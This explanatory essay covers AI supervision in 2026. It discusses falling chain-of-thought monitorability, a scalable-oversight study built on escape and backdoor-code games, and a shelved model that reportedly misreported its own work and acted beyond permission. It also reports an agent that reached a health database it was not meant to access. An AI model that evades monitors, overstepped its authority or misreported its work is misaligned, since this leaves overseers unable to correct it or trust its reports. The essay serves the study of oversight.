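OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most output lengths. Because the gap remains when the two models write about the same amount, shorter reasoning can't explain all of it.

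OpenAI concludes in its safety overview that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, so it does not show how often Astra would try without being told to. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and therefore thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

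The distinction between tasks that need little reasoning and tasks that need a lot makes sense, because a model that has to write down its steps to solve a problem gives the monitor something to read. But how much reasoning a task needs depends on the model. An experienced accountant can do in her head what a trainee has to work out on paper, and a more capable model may likewise need to write less for the same task. If so, models would be able to evade their monitors on more tasks as they improve.

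The safety overview also reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's tests. Better behaviour makes up for weaker monitoring only if violations fall by a larger factor than the monitor's miss rate rises. OpenAI's published statements don't include the figures needed for this comparison, and the findings on behaviour and monitoring both come from the company's own tests.

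OpenAI had reason to expect trouble, because its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues had co-written a paper in mid-2025 that described monitoring a model's reasoning as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. The company responded to Astra by adding more monitoring of the chain of thought. Extra monitors may catch some of what a single monitor misses, but they all read the same, less informative text.

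Developers may be able to reverse the decline in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a paper from October 2026, describes a way of training models to keep information in their chain of thought that distinguishes one possible output from another. The researchers first made some models harder to monitor, for example by training them to write more compressed reasoning or by putting them under direct pressure from a monitor. The paper reports that the new training substantially restored monitorability in these models. It also reports that the training helped monitors predict how other models, which had not been made harder to monitor, would behave in safety tests on three benchmarks.

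Training a model's reasoning directly is risky, because a model that loses reward whenever its reasoning looks bad may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. Kirchner and colleagues raised this concern in 2024. The newer method is meant to avoid this by rewarding information about the output in general instead of punishing particular behaviour. It is still unknown whether the method would work on a model like Astra, but it is a reason not to assume that models must become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

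### Weaker supervisors and stronger models

If people can't follow what a very capable model is doing, they might supervise it with a weaker AI system that they trust. Scientist AI is one proposal of this kind. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such supervision would succeed. They had language models play games in which one side, the "Guard", tries to supervise the other, "Houdini", which tries to escape.

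They scored the players with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If Houdini's rating in a game is *d* points higher than the Guard's, then

**chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))**

Each model has separate ratings for its play as Guard and as Houdini. The Guard wins half the time when its rating equals Houdini's, and about 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower. Each model also has a general rating, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

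They then looked at how skill in each game changes with general capability. They expected a model below some minimum to be hopeless at a game, a model above it to improve steadily, and a model that already plays perfectly to gain nothing more. A simple counting game, in which players take turns to add up to four and try to be the one who reaches 21, roughly followed this pattern. The other games were closer to real supervision:

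| Game | The supervisor's job | What happens as models become more capable | Estimated success when the supervised model is 400 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden killer | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | The judge improves and the debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must find a flaw that somebody hid in a program | Both sides improve, the attacker faster | 10.0% |
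| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | The monitor improves and the AI system stays about the same | 9.4% |

Supervision looks much more successful in debate than in the other games, but its 51.7% success rate there is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, the supervisor fails about nine times out of ten.

The slopes, which show how much performance improves with general capability, are more encouraging than the success rates. In three of the four games, extra capability helped the supervisor more than the system it supervised, so supervision should get easier if both improve together. In Debate and Wargames, the supervised model's general capability made little difference, and the results depended mainly on the supervisor's. This favors AI supervisors, which developers can upgrade, over human supervisors, who don't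 improve with each new release.

Backdoor Code is the exception because more capable models wrote more programs with hidden flaws that worked. The auditor did not miss a larger share of these working flaws when the model that wrote them was more capable.

The estimates in the table already allow for supervision in stages. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, and every stage has to succeed. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but more stages give more chances to fail. Suppose that both sides gain one point of skill for each point of general capability, and that a supervisor has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. According to the formula, its chances against a system 400 points more capable are:

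| Stages | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |

Two stages are best here. If the supervisor has no advantage over an equal opponent, adding a stage lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%. Supervision in stages therefore works only for tasks that already favour the supervisor.

Supervision also has to keep working with each new generation of models. If every generation needs a fresh round of supervision, and each round has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of getting through seven rounds without a failure is about 48%.

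These figures are rough guides at best. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and a model that acts out an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. The hidden flaws were simple enough that people would often have noticed them. Chatbot Arena ratings reflect what people like as well as how capable a model is. The experiments used models from early 2025 or before, so the estimates for large gaps depend on the trends continuing. Engels and colleagues present the work as a first step towards the kind of measured failure rate that regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

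### The model that OpenAI didn't release

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at completing demanding jobs without help. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or hadn't done, and more prone to go ahead without asking for permission. It sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

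*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Jain explained that a model should stay within its limits but shouldn't give up lazily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. For example, an agent that meets a locked folder can stop and ask or look for another way in, and training that rewards finished jobs may encourage it to look for another way in.

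When an agent exceeds its authority, the supervisor has more mistakes to catch. Misreporting makes all of an agent's mistakes harder to catch, because a busy supervisor often checks only the agent's report.

Developers' own tests now provide three comparisons between a new model and an earlier one. The first row relates to Anthropic's argument that a better-behaved model can still pose more risk.

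| Newer model | Compared with | How it behaved | What became harder for a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Deceptive behaviour fell by more than half | Following its methods, for an ordinary user |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer violations of safety and security restrictions | Learning what it is doing from its chain of thought |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | More deception, and more action beyond its authority | Relying on its reports of its own work |

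Two of the three newer models behaved better than the older ones, so greater capability doesn't reliably make behaviour worse. But supervision became harder in some way in all three comparisons. Three comparisons are a small sample, they come from two companies that chose what to test and publish, and each row describes a different difficulty. They are still some evidence against the idea that a model that behaves better will also be easier to supervise.

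OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can hold back a more capable model because it is harder to control. The company could still offer GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only an improvement. The choice might be harder if a competitor had already released a better model.

### Agent incidents in 2026

That summer, people reported AI systems from across the industry behaving in ways their developers hadn't expected. Some incidents involved security breaches. In one, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to an Australian health system's database.

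OpenAI tightened security for work involving Astra. In August, it said a significant number of training and evaluation jobs would stay paused until it had moved them to better-protected environments. It moved safety work first and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning.

The incidents don't show that more capable models misbehave more often. Companies were running more agents, giving them more access and looking harder for problems, and any of these would raise the number of reports. Nobody has published how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so there is no incident rate to compare with earlier years.

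The incidents at OpenAI are more informative about detection. When the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it was still reviewing what its newer models had done during testing, and Rai reports that the company expected it might find more incidents. Any it finds will be ones that nobody stopped at the time, even though the company had expert staff, automated monitors and good reason to watch closely.

### Better models and better help for supervisors

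Progress in AI can also help supervisors. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) described models that point out flaws in summaries. People who saw these critiques found flaws much more often. Larger models were better at criticising their own work, and size improved their critiques more than their summaries. If that pattern held for other work, each new generation of models would improve a supervisor's ability to find mistakes more than it made mistakes harder to find.

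This may not hold generally. Samuel Bowman and colleagues found in the same year that people working with a language model answered questions better than the people or the model did alone. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that other studies have found that the benefits of such teamwork vary greatly with the task. A critique is also one more thing to read, so it may do little to help a supervisor with approval fatigue. And if the critic and the agent are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same mistakes.

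Anthropic's vending machine experiments show what better models and AI supervisors can do and where they fall short. In 2025 the company let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude found suppliers for drinks staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anybody who asked and lost money. Months later, Anthropic tried again with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent that acted as chief executive. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the shop did much better.

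The same system then ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The journalists were probably trying harder to fool it than Anthropic's staff had been. Having an AI chief executive did not guarantee good judgement in the new setting.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that agents have improved fastest at writing software partly because a program can test the result and mistakes show up quickly. Developers can use those tests to train the model, and supervisors can use them to check its work. In programming, capability and ease of checking have therefore tended to go together.

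Other work can't be checked with an automatic test. A qualified lawyer has to judge whether a contract is sound, and nobody can compare a long-term plan with the best possible one. Agents are weakest at these jobs today, according to Reid and colleagues, so fewer people rely on them for them. If agents improve enough for companies to trust them with contracts and plans, supervisors will need to find mistakes without such a test and will depend more on the agent's own account of its reasoning.
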